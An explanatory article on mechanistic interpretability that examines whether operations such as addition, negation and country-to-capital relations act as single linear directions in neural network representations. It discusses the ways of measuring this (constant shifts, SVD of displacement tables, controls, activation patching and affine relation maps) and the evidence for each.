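# Whether arithmetic and relational operations act as linear directions in neural network representations

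## What would it mean for an operation to be a direction?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until they determine an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how these numbers produce the network's behaviour. They have found that many properties of an input, such as the sentiment of a film review or the language of a sentence, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Operations differ from properties because they turn inputs into outputs, as in adding five, comparing two numbers or going from a country to its capital. Whether a network carries out such an operation by moving along a fixed direction is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what that means.

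### Representations, directions and transformers

A representation is the vector (an ordered list) of activations, or internal numbers, that a network holds for an input at a given layer and position. If the list has 4,000 entries, the representation is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector whose length we ignore. A representation's projection on a direction is how far it extends along that direction. To calculate it, we multiply the representation entry by entry with a vector of length one that points that way, then add up the products. For example, the projection of (2, 1) on the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

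Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, split a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and keep one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back in. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

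h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn and MLP are its two parts. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The attention part has several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can read from, computes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. In the prompt "3 + 4 =", the vector at the equals sign starts with no information about the 3 or the 4, so attention heads have to bring it there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (the original transformer replaced negative entries with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network multiplies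 the final vector, entry by entry, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. A token with a larger sum is more likely to come next.

Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the representation, so every operation is an addition in a trivial sense. But that vector can be quite different for different inputs, because the attention weights and the output of the nonlinear function depend on the input. The question is whether an operation adds the same vector, or at least a vector along the same direction, whatever it operates on.

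### The hypothesis for properties

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers used it with different meanings. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three senses in which a property can be a direction. In the subspace sense, word pairs that differ only in the property have vector differences that point the same way. For example, "queen" minus "king" points in roughly the same direction as "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) predicts the property. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to the representation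 changes the property in the output without changing others.

Park and colleagues define the direction of a property using pairs of words that differ only in that property. The property has the direction g if, for every such pair, γ(second word) − γ(first word) = αg for some positive number α, where γ(y) is the vector that the model stores for an output word y. The number α may vary from pair to pair, so the definition fixes the direction of the difference but not its length. They proved from this definition that g can also be used to measure the property. If the next word must be one of the pair, the log-odds between the two words are proportional to the projection of the final representation on g. To intervene on the property, they use a companion vector, defined on contexts instead of output words. Adding it raises the odds of the property without changing the odds of any property that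 can vary independently.

They then tested 27 properties in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. For each property, they averaged the vector differences between the words in all pairs but one, then checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 properties, the pairs aligned with the average far better than random pairs of words did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The 27 include the relation between country and capital, which could equally well be called an operation. But the test compares stored output vectors, which are the same whatever the prompt, so it does not examine how the network gets from "France" to "Paris". The theory also covers only the last layer.

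Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems right, because there is good evidence for many properties and clear counterexamples for others. But even if the hypothesis held without exception, it would not follow that operations are directions, as a network that handles whole numbers shows.

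If a network gives each number its own direction, with v₄ for 4, v₇ for 7 and so on, all at right angles to one another, then every property of the form "the number is 7" lies on a direction, as the hypothesis requires. Adding 3 takes v₄ to v₇ and v₅ to v₈, but the two changes, v₇ − v₄ and v₈ − v₅, are at right angles. The change from 7 to 10 points partly backwards relative to the change from 4 to 7, at an angle of 120 degrees. No single vector therefore describes "add 3" in this network. If the network instead stored each number n as n times one vector u, adding 3 would always mean adding 3u.

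A third possibility is that the operation is a rotation, as on a clock face. Each hour has its own direction from the centre, but adding three hours is a quarter turn, so the move from 4 to 7 points in the opposite direction to the move from 10 to 1. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), traced some of the confusion to the usual definition of a linear representation, which combines the idea that features have one dimension with the idea that they add and scale as vectors do. Hours on a clock face can add and scale this way and still need two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles.

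### Four claims about adding 3 to 4

The phrase "the operation is a direction" can mean at least four things, and people often cite results that support one as evidence for another.

In the most literal sense, an operation is a direction if applying it shifts the representation by a fixed vector. Suppose the operation is adding 3, and h(n) is the representation of n. Then h(7) = h(4) + s, and adding the same s takes h(5) to h(8) and h(40) to h(43). Researchers can test this by subtracting the representation before the operation from the one after it, for many inputs, and checking whether the differences agree. They never agree perfectly, so the claim always allows for some residual error (unrelated to the residual stream).

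Another claim is that the result lies on one direction. After the network has processed "3 + 4", some projection of its representation tracks the sum, so it has the same value for 3 + 4, 1 + 6 and 5 + 2, and a higher one for 5 + 4. When the network compares two numbers, the sign of a projection might indicate whether the first is larger, so it would be negative for 3 and 4. This is the ordinary hypothesis about properties, with the answer as the property. It doesn't specify how the network arrived at the answer, so a network that looked up every sum in a memorised table and wrote the result along a line would satisfy it.

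The direction from which one can read the sum (a probe) need not be the direction in which addition moves representations (a shift). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why the two are different mathematical objects even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose one rewrites all representations with the first coordinate multiplied by ten. A shift is a difference between two representations, so its first entry is also multiplied by ten. But a probe's first entry must be divided by ten to keep its readings the same. Park and colleagues showed that a rewriting of this kind at the last layer leaves every output probability unchanged if the output vectors are adjusted to match. So whether a shift and a probe point in the same direction depends on a choice of coordinates that the network's behaviour does not determine.

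The third claim is that the operands, such as 3 and 4, each lie on directions and the network combines them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) considers how one vector could represent two things at once. If x stands for 3 and y for 4, the plain sum x + y loses their order. This doesn't matter for addition, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are equal, but a network that has to subtract or compare needs to track which number came first. It can do so by multiplying each operand's vector by a different matrix and storing Ax + By, which lets later layers read the operands separately. However, storing both operands doesn't produce the answer. If every number has its own direction, v₃ + v₄ does not resemble v₇, so the network still has to compute 7, presumably in its MLP layers.

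The fourth claim is that a vector selects which operation the network performs. If the network is given 3 and 4 with no instruction, inserting one vector into its residual stream makes it output 7, and inserting another makes it output 12. The vector acts as a switch, and later layers do the arithmetic by a method the claim doesn't specify. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim about shifts because both involve adding a vector, and sometimes the same vector does both. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), a theoretical paper, cites experiments in which adding one "get capital" vector to the vector for "Poland" or "China" gave the right capital. In that case, the vector that marks the task also shifts the country's vector to its capital's. Addition needs different vectors for the two roles, because the switch for "add" is the same whether the prompt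 contains 3 or 300, but a shift has to be larger for 300.

Most of these differences disappear in a hypothetical network that represents each number n as n times a fixed vector u. The operands then lie on a direction, their plain sum is 3u + 4u = 7u, the result lies on that same direction, and adding 3 is a shift by 3u. This picture is so natural that it probably explains why people conflate the claims. Real networks do not have to work this way, and the evidence supports the four claims to different degrees. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a study in which the numbers that language models use for two-digit addition lie on a spiral, which casts doubt on the simple picture for operands.

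### Why the answer matters

Directions are useful in practice largely because a single vector is easy to find and use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical methods (2026), describes the standard steering method, which takes the difference v between a model's activations on contrasting inputs and adds a multiple αv to the residual stream while the model runs. If operations were fixed shifts, the same method would work for them. A researcher could keep one vector for "add 3", look for it in the difference between two representations to see whether the network had added 3, and insert it to make the network add 3.

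The weaker claims explain less of the computation. If researchers find only a direction that encodes the result, they can read the answer off the representation, and perhaps overwrite it, but they can't tell whether the network computed the answer or recalled it. A vector that only selects the operation lets them switch the network from addition to multiplication, but doesn't show how the network carries out either one. Knowing only the directions that encode the operands would tell them what went into the computation, but not what the network did with those inputs.

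*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) formally distinguishes features that a network stores as part of a weighted sum from features that a linear probe can recover, and the first does not guarantee the second. A successful probe may also be a poor tool for control. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A property such as toxicity would then appear along two directions, one for the current word and one for the word before. A probe trained on only one position may find just the copy, and subtracting that copy would leave the current word's toxicity in place. They also point to several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it.

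Researchers can still manipulate an operation that is not a single direction. Engels and colleagues moved a model's representation around the circle of days or months while the model did modular addition (sums that wrap around, as when four days after Friday is Tuesday), and the model's answers changed as predicted. To do this, they needed a plane and a position on a circle within it. Adding one fixed vector would have moved some days the right way and others the wrong way.

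## How is the single-direction claim stated, and how is its error measured?

Let x be an input, such as a number or a word, and T an operation, such as adding 3. If h(x) is the representation of x at some chosen layer and token position, the claim that T acts along a single direction is

h(Tx) = h(x) + g(x)v + e(x).

The vector v has length one and is the same for every input. The number g(x) is the size of the step along v for input x, and the vector e(x) is the residual error, the part of the change that this step doesn't account for. Any v and g satisfy the equation if e(x) has no size limit, so it becomes a claim about a network only once we restrict how g(x) may vary between inputs and how large e(x) may get.

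We also have to choose which two representations to compare. We can run the network on x and on Tx, and compare the same layer and position in both runs. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, did this with sentences such as "The company hired new engineers" and "The company did not hire new engineers", where T is negation. Or we can compare two points in a single run. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took a model's intermediate-layer vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, and related it to the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet".

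Comparing two runs shows how the network arranges its representations, for instance that 7 lies a certain step away from 4, but it doesn't show that the network takes this step when it computes 4 + 3. Comparing vectors within a single run is closer to the computation, but a fixed step then also has to account for everything else the layers in between do to the vector.

### How the step size may vary

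In the strictest version, the constant shift, g is constant, so the operation adds the same vector to every representation. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) assumes a form of the linear representation hypothesis for properties in which the network represents an input as Ac, where c is a list of the values of the input's properties and A is a fixed matrix. If an operation changes c to c + δ, the representation changes by Aδ, so the shift is constant if δ is the same for every input. Adding 3 meets this condition if the property is the number's size, but not if each number has its own direction.

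A looser version lets the step size depend linearly on the representation, so that g(x) = w · h(x) for some fixed vector w. The equation then becomes

h(Tx) = (I + vwᵀ)h(x) + e(x),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and vwᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of v. Doubling is an example. If the network represents n as n times a vector u, then going from n to 2n takes a step of nu, which grows with n. Flipping a sign is another. If a network marks odd numbers with +u and even numbers with −u, adding 1 moves the odd ones by −2u and the even ones by +2u. *Residual Alignment* (2024) arrives at matrices of the same form for a different process, the steps that a single input takes from layer to layer in a network that sorts inputs into two classes.

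The loosest version leaves g free, so each input may take a step of any size along v, and every displacement vector is a multiple of v plus a residual error. "Rank-one plus residual" describes this version, though it does not seem to be an established name. Park and colleagues' definition is of this kind, but it also requires every step to have the same sign. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) had earlier argued in *RAND-WALK* that, for each relation between words, the two words of any pair differ by a fixed vector μ plus a small noise vector. They labelled this claim RELATIONS=LINES. It describes a constant shift with noise, but their test allows the step size to vary.

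Leaving g free can make the claim almost empty. If a network represents each number n only as n·u, squaring moves the representation of n by (n² − n)u, and any other operation from numbers to numbers also moves representations along u. The claim is informative only if the representations also vary in other directions, so that the operation could have moved them along those instead.

An affine map multiplies the representation by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Constant shifts, linear step sizes and rotations are all special cases, although rotations usually don't move representations along any single direction. With 4,000 dimensions, an affine map has about 16 million adjustable numbers and a constant shift has 4,000, so a good fit by an affine map is much less surprising than one by a constant shift.

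### The displacement table

To test any of these versions, take N inputs, subtract h(x) from h(Tx) for each, and write the resulting displacement vectors as the rows of a table D. With three inputs and two dimensions, the rows might be (2, 4), (1, 2) and (3, 6). Each row is a multiple of (1, 2), so one can rebuild the whole table from the column of multipliers 2, 1, 3 and the single row (1, 2). Tables with this property have rank one. The free version of the claim is therefore

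D = gvᵀ + E,

where the column g lists the step sizes and the rows of E are the residual errors.

The best estimate of a constant shift is the mean displacement m. The leftover share measures the error of this estimate. It is the sum of the squared lengths of the displacements after subtracting m from each, divided by the sum of their original squared lengths. It is 0 if all the displacements are identical and 1 if their mean is zero.

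For a free step size, the standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD). It first finds the direction for which the squared projections of the rows add up to the largest total, and this total is σ₁², the square of the top singular value. It then finds the best direction at right angles to that one, which gives σ₂², and so on. Together the squares add up to the summed squared lengths of all the rows, so the leftover share after the best single direction is

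1 − σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

This can never exceed the leftover share after a constant shift, because a free step size still allows the same step m for every input. It makes sense to report both, since a large gap between them means that the inputs share a direction but take steps of different sizes, or even opposite signs.

Some papers report the same quantity as a stable rank, which is the inverse of the top direction's share. A stable rank of 1 means that one direction holds everything, and 2 means that the top direction holds half. *ResWAM* (2026) measured it in models that predict images and actions for robots, both for the image features of future video frames and for the change that leads to them. On one benchmark, the stable rank averaged 3.08 for the features, a top-direction share of roughly a third, and 5.48 for the changes, a share of less than a fifth. Each row of the data was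 a part of an image, so this doesn't test whether an operation acts as a single direction, but it shows that changes can be spread over more directions than the representations they connect.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a top singular value of about 7,440 and a second just under 15 for a product of weight matrices in a small transformer's attention. The square of the second is about four millionths of the square of the first. This illustrates a nearly exact case of "rank one plus a small error", although it concerns weights rather than displacements.

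D has to stay uncentred for this purpose because its mean row is the constant shift itself, and many statistical routines subtract that row before an SVD. If adding 1 moves every number by exactly u, all the rows equal u, and centring turns the table into zeros. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies the SVD to the raw differences. Aljaafari and colleagues subtract the mean first, so their subspaces describe how an operation's displacements vary around their average, and they use the average direction separately. They also compared the average direction with a top singular direction. The cosine between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles) ranged from 0.459 for changes of quantifier to 0.810 for replacing a general term with a specific one, so two reasonable ways of picking an operation's direction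 can give rather different vectors.

A third measure is the mean cosine between displacements. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, scale every displacement to length one, take the cosine for every pair, and average. This measures agreement in direction and disregards step size. They also derived how it relates to the mean. If all N displacements have length one, the share that a constant shift explains is

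1/N + (N − 1)/N × mean cosine.

Even if N displacements are unrelated and the mean cosine between them is 0, their mean explains 1/N of their total squared length, because each displacement contributed to the mean. With 50 pairs, the typical cosine between a displacement and the mean direction is therefore about 0.14.

Arora and colleagues stacked the difference vectors between the words of each relation and computed the top singular vectors. The difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.51 with the first singular vector and 0.035 with the second. They concluded that one direction represents the relation and the rest behaves like random noise. But a vector whose cosine with a direction is 0.51 has only about 26% of its squared length along that direction, so the "noise" makes up most of a typical difference vector. The 0.035 is also weaker evidence than it looks if it averages signed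 values, since large positive and negative projections cancel. They nearly have to cancel when the first singular vector lies close to the mean difference vector.

Even 50 unrelated displacements seem to share a direction slightly when the direction is fitted to them, so we should measure the error on pairs left out of the fit. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) did this with cross-validation and found that the first basis vector of a word relation captured much more than any other. But if the step size is free, we need the representation after the operation to calculate how far a new displacement extends along v. The study of world models (networks that predict how an environment develops) makes this point about its own projections, which measure how much of a change the directions can capture but do not show whether we could predict it in advance.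 To predict the change, we also need a rule that gives g(x) from h(x) alone.

### Ten integers on a line, a circle and a helix

The measures can disagree, as the integers from 1 to 10 show. Suppose a network represents each integer n as nu, where u is a fixed vector. Adding 1 always moves the representation by u, so every measure gives a perfect score. Doubling moves the ten representations by u, 2u and so on up to 10u. A constant shift explains 79% of the total squared length of these moves, and a shift along u whose size can vary with n explains all of it.

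Now suppose the network places the numbers around a circle of radius 1, with ten numbers to a full turn, so that 11 coincides with 1. Adding 1 moves each number by a vector of length 0.62, and each of these vectors points 36 degrees further round than the one before. The ten vectors are spread evenly around the circle, so their mean is zero and a constant shift explains nothing. Every direction in the plane explains 50%, which is the most any single direction can explain. A rotation by 36 degrees describes the operation exactly, so the remaining error comes from fitting the wrong kind of map, not from noise.

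Researchers have reported that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a circle and a line. How well a constant shift describes addition on a helix depends on the number added. On a helix with radius 1, ten numbers to a turn, and a rise of 0.1 per number, adding 1 moves a number around the circle by a squared distance of 0.382 and up by a squared distance of 0.01. Only the upward move is the same for every number, so a constant shift explains 0.01/0.392, or about 2.6%, of the total squared change. Adding 10 completes a full turn and moves every number up by exactly 1, so a constant shift explains 100%.

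| Representation and operation | Share a constant shift explains | Share the best single direction explains | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, add 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Line, double | 79% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Odd (+u) or even (−u) only, add 1 | 0% | 100% | −0.11 |
| Circle, add 1 | 0% | 50% | −0.11 |
| Helix, add 1 | 2.6% | 49% | −0.08 |
| Helix, add 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

An affine map fits every row exactly. In the odd-or-even row, half of the numbers move one way and half move the opposite way, but the fit is still perfect because the SVD treats a vector and its opposite as the same direction. A claim that an operation moves everything the same way therefore also requires checking the signs of the steps.

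The measured error also depends on which inputs are tested. Adding 1 on the circle to 1, 2 and 3 gives three displacements within 72 degrees of one another, and a constant shift fitted to them explains 76% of their squared length. The displacements for 6, 7 and 8 point in exactly the opposite directions. For those inputs, the same shift gives a squared error more than three times the squared length of the displacements, which is worse than predicting no movement.

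### Controls

A leftover share of, say, 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what share an arbitrary set of displacements would leave. The most informative control for relations between pairs is to shuffle the pairs. If country names sit in one region of the space and capital cities in another, every displacement from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. The mean cosine would then be fairly high even if the network did not encode which capital belongs to which country.

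Fournier and colleagues tested for this with word2vec, a set of word vectors learned from news text, on 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. They kept the first word of each pair, shuffled the second words, and scored how often two true displacements were more alike than two shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance. For inflections, such as singular to plural, the mean cosine was 0.295 for true pairs and 0.111 for shuffled ones, and the score was 0.851. For encyclopedic relations, a group that includes capitals, the mean cosine was 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones, and the score was 0.559. Most of the apparent agreement among encyclopedic relations therefore came from the two regions. Random pairings of words from different relations of the same broad type had a mean cosine of 0.260, higher than that of the true pairs.

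A separate test uses random subspaces to check whether a direction fitted to an operation is related to that operation. Aljaafari and colleagues took six operations on sentences, with 300 pairs for each, and compared how far an operation's own displacements and those of the other five extend into its four-dimensional subspace. At the best layers of four models, the ratio of own to other squared lengths lay between 1.16 and 2.07, which was significant against 1,000 random subspaces. For negation and antonyms, however, the ratio fell below 1 in several cases, meaning that the other operations' displacements fitted the subspace better than the operation's own.

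That study also had a problem that no random control can solve. A displacement contains every difference between two inputs, including the difference in the correct answer. Negating a sentence, swapping in an antonym and changing a quantifier all turned a statement that follows from the premise into one that contradicts it. The three operations could share a direction because they change the answer in the same way. The study included further controls, but it notes that only a dataset that pairs every operation with every answer would settle whether this is the cause.

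The leftover, e(x), is also worth testing because it may have structure of its own, as it does on the circle. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) looked at models that place images and captions in one space. For phrases such as "not a cat", it tested whether the part of the phrase's vector at right angles to the vector for "cat" helped to tell which images fit the phrase. For 77 negated concepts, the average score was 0.65, against 0.50 for 1,000 random directions per concept. The leftover was only at the 80th percentile of the random directions, so any signal it carries is weak.

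### Layers and coordinates

Results for the same operation can depend on where in the network it is measured. In the experiments with sentences, the ratio described above stayed near 1 in the early layers and peaked between 59% and 97% of the way through the network. It was also lower in the residual stream than in the separate outputs of attention and MLP layers. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset, and the same must hold for claims about operations. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one should at least do the same for the random controls.

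A deeper problem is that the shares depend on the coordinates. Multiplying all the entries of every representation by ten changes none of the shares, but multiplying only some of them does. Stretching the helix's height by a factor of ten, so that it rises by 1 per number, increases the share of adding 1 that a constant shift explains from 2.6% to 72%. The stretch changes no information, since later layers can adjust their weights to match. If the displacements are all multiples of v, they remain multiples of one vector after any such change of coordinates, so an error of zero stays zero. In real networks, however, the error is never zero, so its size depends on the coordinates.

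Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes lengths and angles. Their "causal inner product" places properties that can vary independently, such as language and gender, at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the model's stored output vectors, which in effect shrinks directions in which those vectors vary a lot. This rules out most inner products, and they chose one of the rest for convenience. Lee and colleagues add that later work weakened the evidence for the causal inner product, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. There is no agreed way to choose an inner product for the layers before the last, which the theory doesn't cover and where most of the computation happens.

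### Does the error change the answer?

Geometric error depends on the choice of coordinates, so it makes sense to measure error by its effect on the network's output. Hernandez and colleagues replace the network's computation from subject to answer with an affine map, decode the result with the network's own output layer, and define faithfulness as how often the most likely first token matches the network's. They estimate the map from eight examples by measuring how the final vector responds to small changes in the subject's vector. The estimated matrix produced changes that were too small, so they multiply it by a constant greater than one. For comparison, they run the same test with a constant shift equal to the average difference between the final and subject vectors.

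A constant shift with a larger geometric error can have higher faithfulness. On the original helix, a constant shift leaves 97% of adding 1 unexplained. But it raises the height of every number by exactly 0.1, so if the later layers use only the height, the network is always right and faithfulness is 100%. For adding 101, a constant shift leaves only 0.4% unexplained, because the height increases by 10.1 while the position on the circle changes by the same amount as for adding 1. But if the later layers pick the nearest number on the helix, faithfulness is 0%. For example, the shift takes 4 to a point just above 104, because it misses the last 36 degrees of the turn, and the network answers 104 instead of 105.

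Activation patching intervenes in the network itself, whereas faithfulness tests an approximation from outside. Researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They copied activations from a run with the inputs 60 and 10 into a run with the inputs 3 and 10. If the activations carried the value of the larger number, the model should answer 60. If they carried its position, the model should answer 3, the first number in the second prompt. When patching worked, the model answered 3.

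To test a single direction u, one copies only the projection on it:

h_new = h_old + (u · h_source − u · h_old)u.

The patch leaves every component at right angles to u unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If 80 of 100 patches in the example above produce the number in the predicted position, the IIA is 80%.

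The direction u can come from the mean displacement or from an SVD, but neither method takes the network's behaviour into account. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does so by starting with a direction or subspace, patching along it for many pairs of inputs, and adjusting it by gradient descent to make the predicted answers as likely as possible. Hindupur and colleagues used DAS wherever the directions of greatest variance had no effect on the answer. Because DAS searches for an effect, a fair test needs pairs that it did not train on. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that even then, a patch can change the answer for misleading reasons.

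IIA counts only whether the top answer changes. Logit recovery also registers partial effects. A logit is the score that a network gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, and LD is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. The recovery is

(LD_patched − LD_unpatched) / (LD_source − LD_unpatched).

Suppose the difference is −4 without the patch and +4 in the source run. A patch that brings it to +2 recovers 75% and flips the answer. A patch that brings it to −1 recovers 37.5% but doesn't flip the answer, so it counts as a failure under IIA.

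In real models, too, clearly separated subspaces don't guarantee an effect on behaviour. Of the four models in the study of sentence operations, Gemma-4B had the most clearly separated subspaces, with the highest ratio of 2.07. But when Aljaafari and colleagues added the corresponding directions to its residual stream, its answers hardly ever changed, while the other three models' answers did. Conversely, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that in a model that adds and subtracts numbers given as text or as images, the four tasks share a function even though their coordinates don't match. Copying a subspace directly from one task to another recovered only 45.5% of the causal effect on average, but applying a single scaled rotation first raised this to 91.4%.

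## Are relations between words and facts single directions?

Long before today's language models, researchers tried to describe relations between words, such as a country and its capital, as operations on vectors. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) traces this work to two proposals. In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, which represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives approximately the object's vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described relations as offsets, or constant shifts. To get from a country to its capital, or from one verb tense to another, one adds a vector that is roughly the same for every pair with that relation.

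An offset cannot map different inputs to the same output. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but adding the same vector to both of their representations leaves them exactly as far apart as before. An offset also cannot describe a relation that returns the original word when applied twice. If adding d takes "hot" to "cold" and adding d again takes "cold" back to "hot", then 2d must be zero, and so must d. A matrix can handle both cases, since it can delete the dimensions in which the two musicians differ, or reverse the sign of the one in which "hot" and "cold" differ. However, a matrix has far more adjustable numbers, so it fits more easily.

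### Offsets and the analogy test

The best-known evidence for offsets comes from the analogy test. To complete "France is to Paris as Poland is to …", researchers compute Paris − France + Poland and find the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The answer is correct if that word is "Warsaw".

But the standard test excludes the three words in the question as answers, which inflates the scores. Suppose Poland is at (0, 0), Warsaw at (4, 0) and Berlin at (9, 0), and the offset from France to Paris is (0, 1). Adding this offset to Poland gives (0, 1), which is 1 away from Poland, 4.1 from Warsaw and 9.1 from Berlin. The nearest word is "Poland", so the offset has failed. With "Poland" excluded, the answer is "Warsaw" and the offset passes, even though it is at right angles to the offset from Poland to Warsaw, and an offset of zero would also pass.

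A high score may therefore show only that the two words in a pair are close neighbours. Inflected forms usually are, because words like "cat" and "cats" occur in similar texts. Fournier and colleagues avoid this problem by directly comparing the displacements of true and shuffled pairs, without searching for a nearest word. On this measure, offsets scored well for inflections but little better than chance for encyclopedic relations such as capitals.

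### An affine map from subject to answer

Hernandez and colleagues applied the matrix proposal to language models. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector at the last token of the name, at some intermediate layer. Let o be the vector at the last token of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the layers in between compute a function o = F(s). This function is complicated in general, but it could still be nearly affine across the subjects to which a relation applies.

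To find out, they measured how o responds to small changes in s. If raising the fifth entry of s by 0.01 raises the ninth entry of o by 0.02, the derivative of the ninth entry with respect to the fifth is 2. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, J. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 entries, it has almost 17 million entries. Near a particular subject s₀,

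F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀),

which is an affine map. They calculated its matrix and its fixed vector for eight subjects of a relation, each time putting the other seven subjects and their answers at the start of the prompt as examples. The averages are a matrix W and a vector b, and the final map is

o ≈ βWs + b.

The constant β is a correction, needed because derivatives describe only small changes. For the sports that athletes play, moving from one subject's vector to another's changed GPT-J's output about 2.5 times as much as the derivatives predicted. For capitals, it changed the output about 4.2 times as much. With β at 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, which matched GPT-J's own answer 17% of the time on average. The match rate rose to 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25, the chosen value.

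The scores come from subjects not used in the estimate, because a matrix with 17 million entries can fit eight examples in countless ways. A linear regression on the same eight examples did worse, so the derivatives evidently contain information about the computation that is missing from the examples.

The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. There are 26 factual relations, 8 from common sense, 6 linguistic ones, and 7 that capture stereotypes, such as the gender associated with an occupation. The tests included only facts that the model itself got right. Faithfulness, or agreement with the model's own first token, varied enormously in GPT-J:

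| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Pokémon to its next evolution | 44 | 15% |
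| Person to father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% |

Hernandez and colleagues count 48% of the relations as successes. The wording of the prompt made little difference, with four ways of asking for a capital scoring between 84% and 87%. Mostly the same relations succeeded and failed in two other models, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. The relations that failed worst have names of people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible answers is too large to encode linearly at one layer. This can't be the whole explanation, since antonyms have twice as many different answers as Pokémon evolutions and did far better.

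Some of the middling scores are too high because only the first token counts. The 69 universities in the dataset have just 37 different first tokens, so a map can score well on "which university did this person attend?" by producing "University".

### The constant shift as a baseline

Two baselines performed much worse than the affine map. One added a constant shift, the average of o − s, to s. The other decoded s directly with the model's output layer, which assumes that the operation leaves s unchanged.

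For many-to-one relations, the reason is probably the same as for Davis and Armstrong. The dataset has 513 musicians and six instruments. A constant shift leaves everything that distinguishes the musicians in the vector, including where they were born and when they lived. That information can push the output towards the wrong token, but a matrix can remove most of it.

The baseline is also a harsh test of the idea that relations are shifts, because s and o come from different layers, which may use different coordinates. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't get from "France" to "Paris" by adding a fixed vector between those two layers, but it doesn't show whether the vectors for countries and capitals at a single layer differ by a fixed vector.

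Might the affine maps themselves amount to movement along one direction? The evidence on this comes from an editing experiment. Suppose we want the model to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Hernandez and colleagues take the output vector o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and work backwards through the map to the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The exact inverse works badly because it divides by the singular values of W, so noise in a direction with a singular value of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. The researchers therefore kept only the largest singular values and searched for the number that made the edits most successful. That number ranged from 17 for the gender of a first name to 243 for antonyms, and was 68 for capitals. These ranks are the best for editing, and the maps might still decode answers at lower ranks. But the results suggest that the maps use dozens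 or hundreds of the 4,096 directions rather than a single one.

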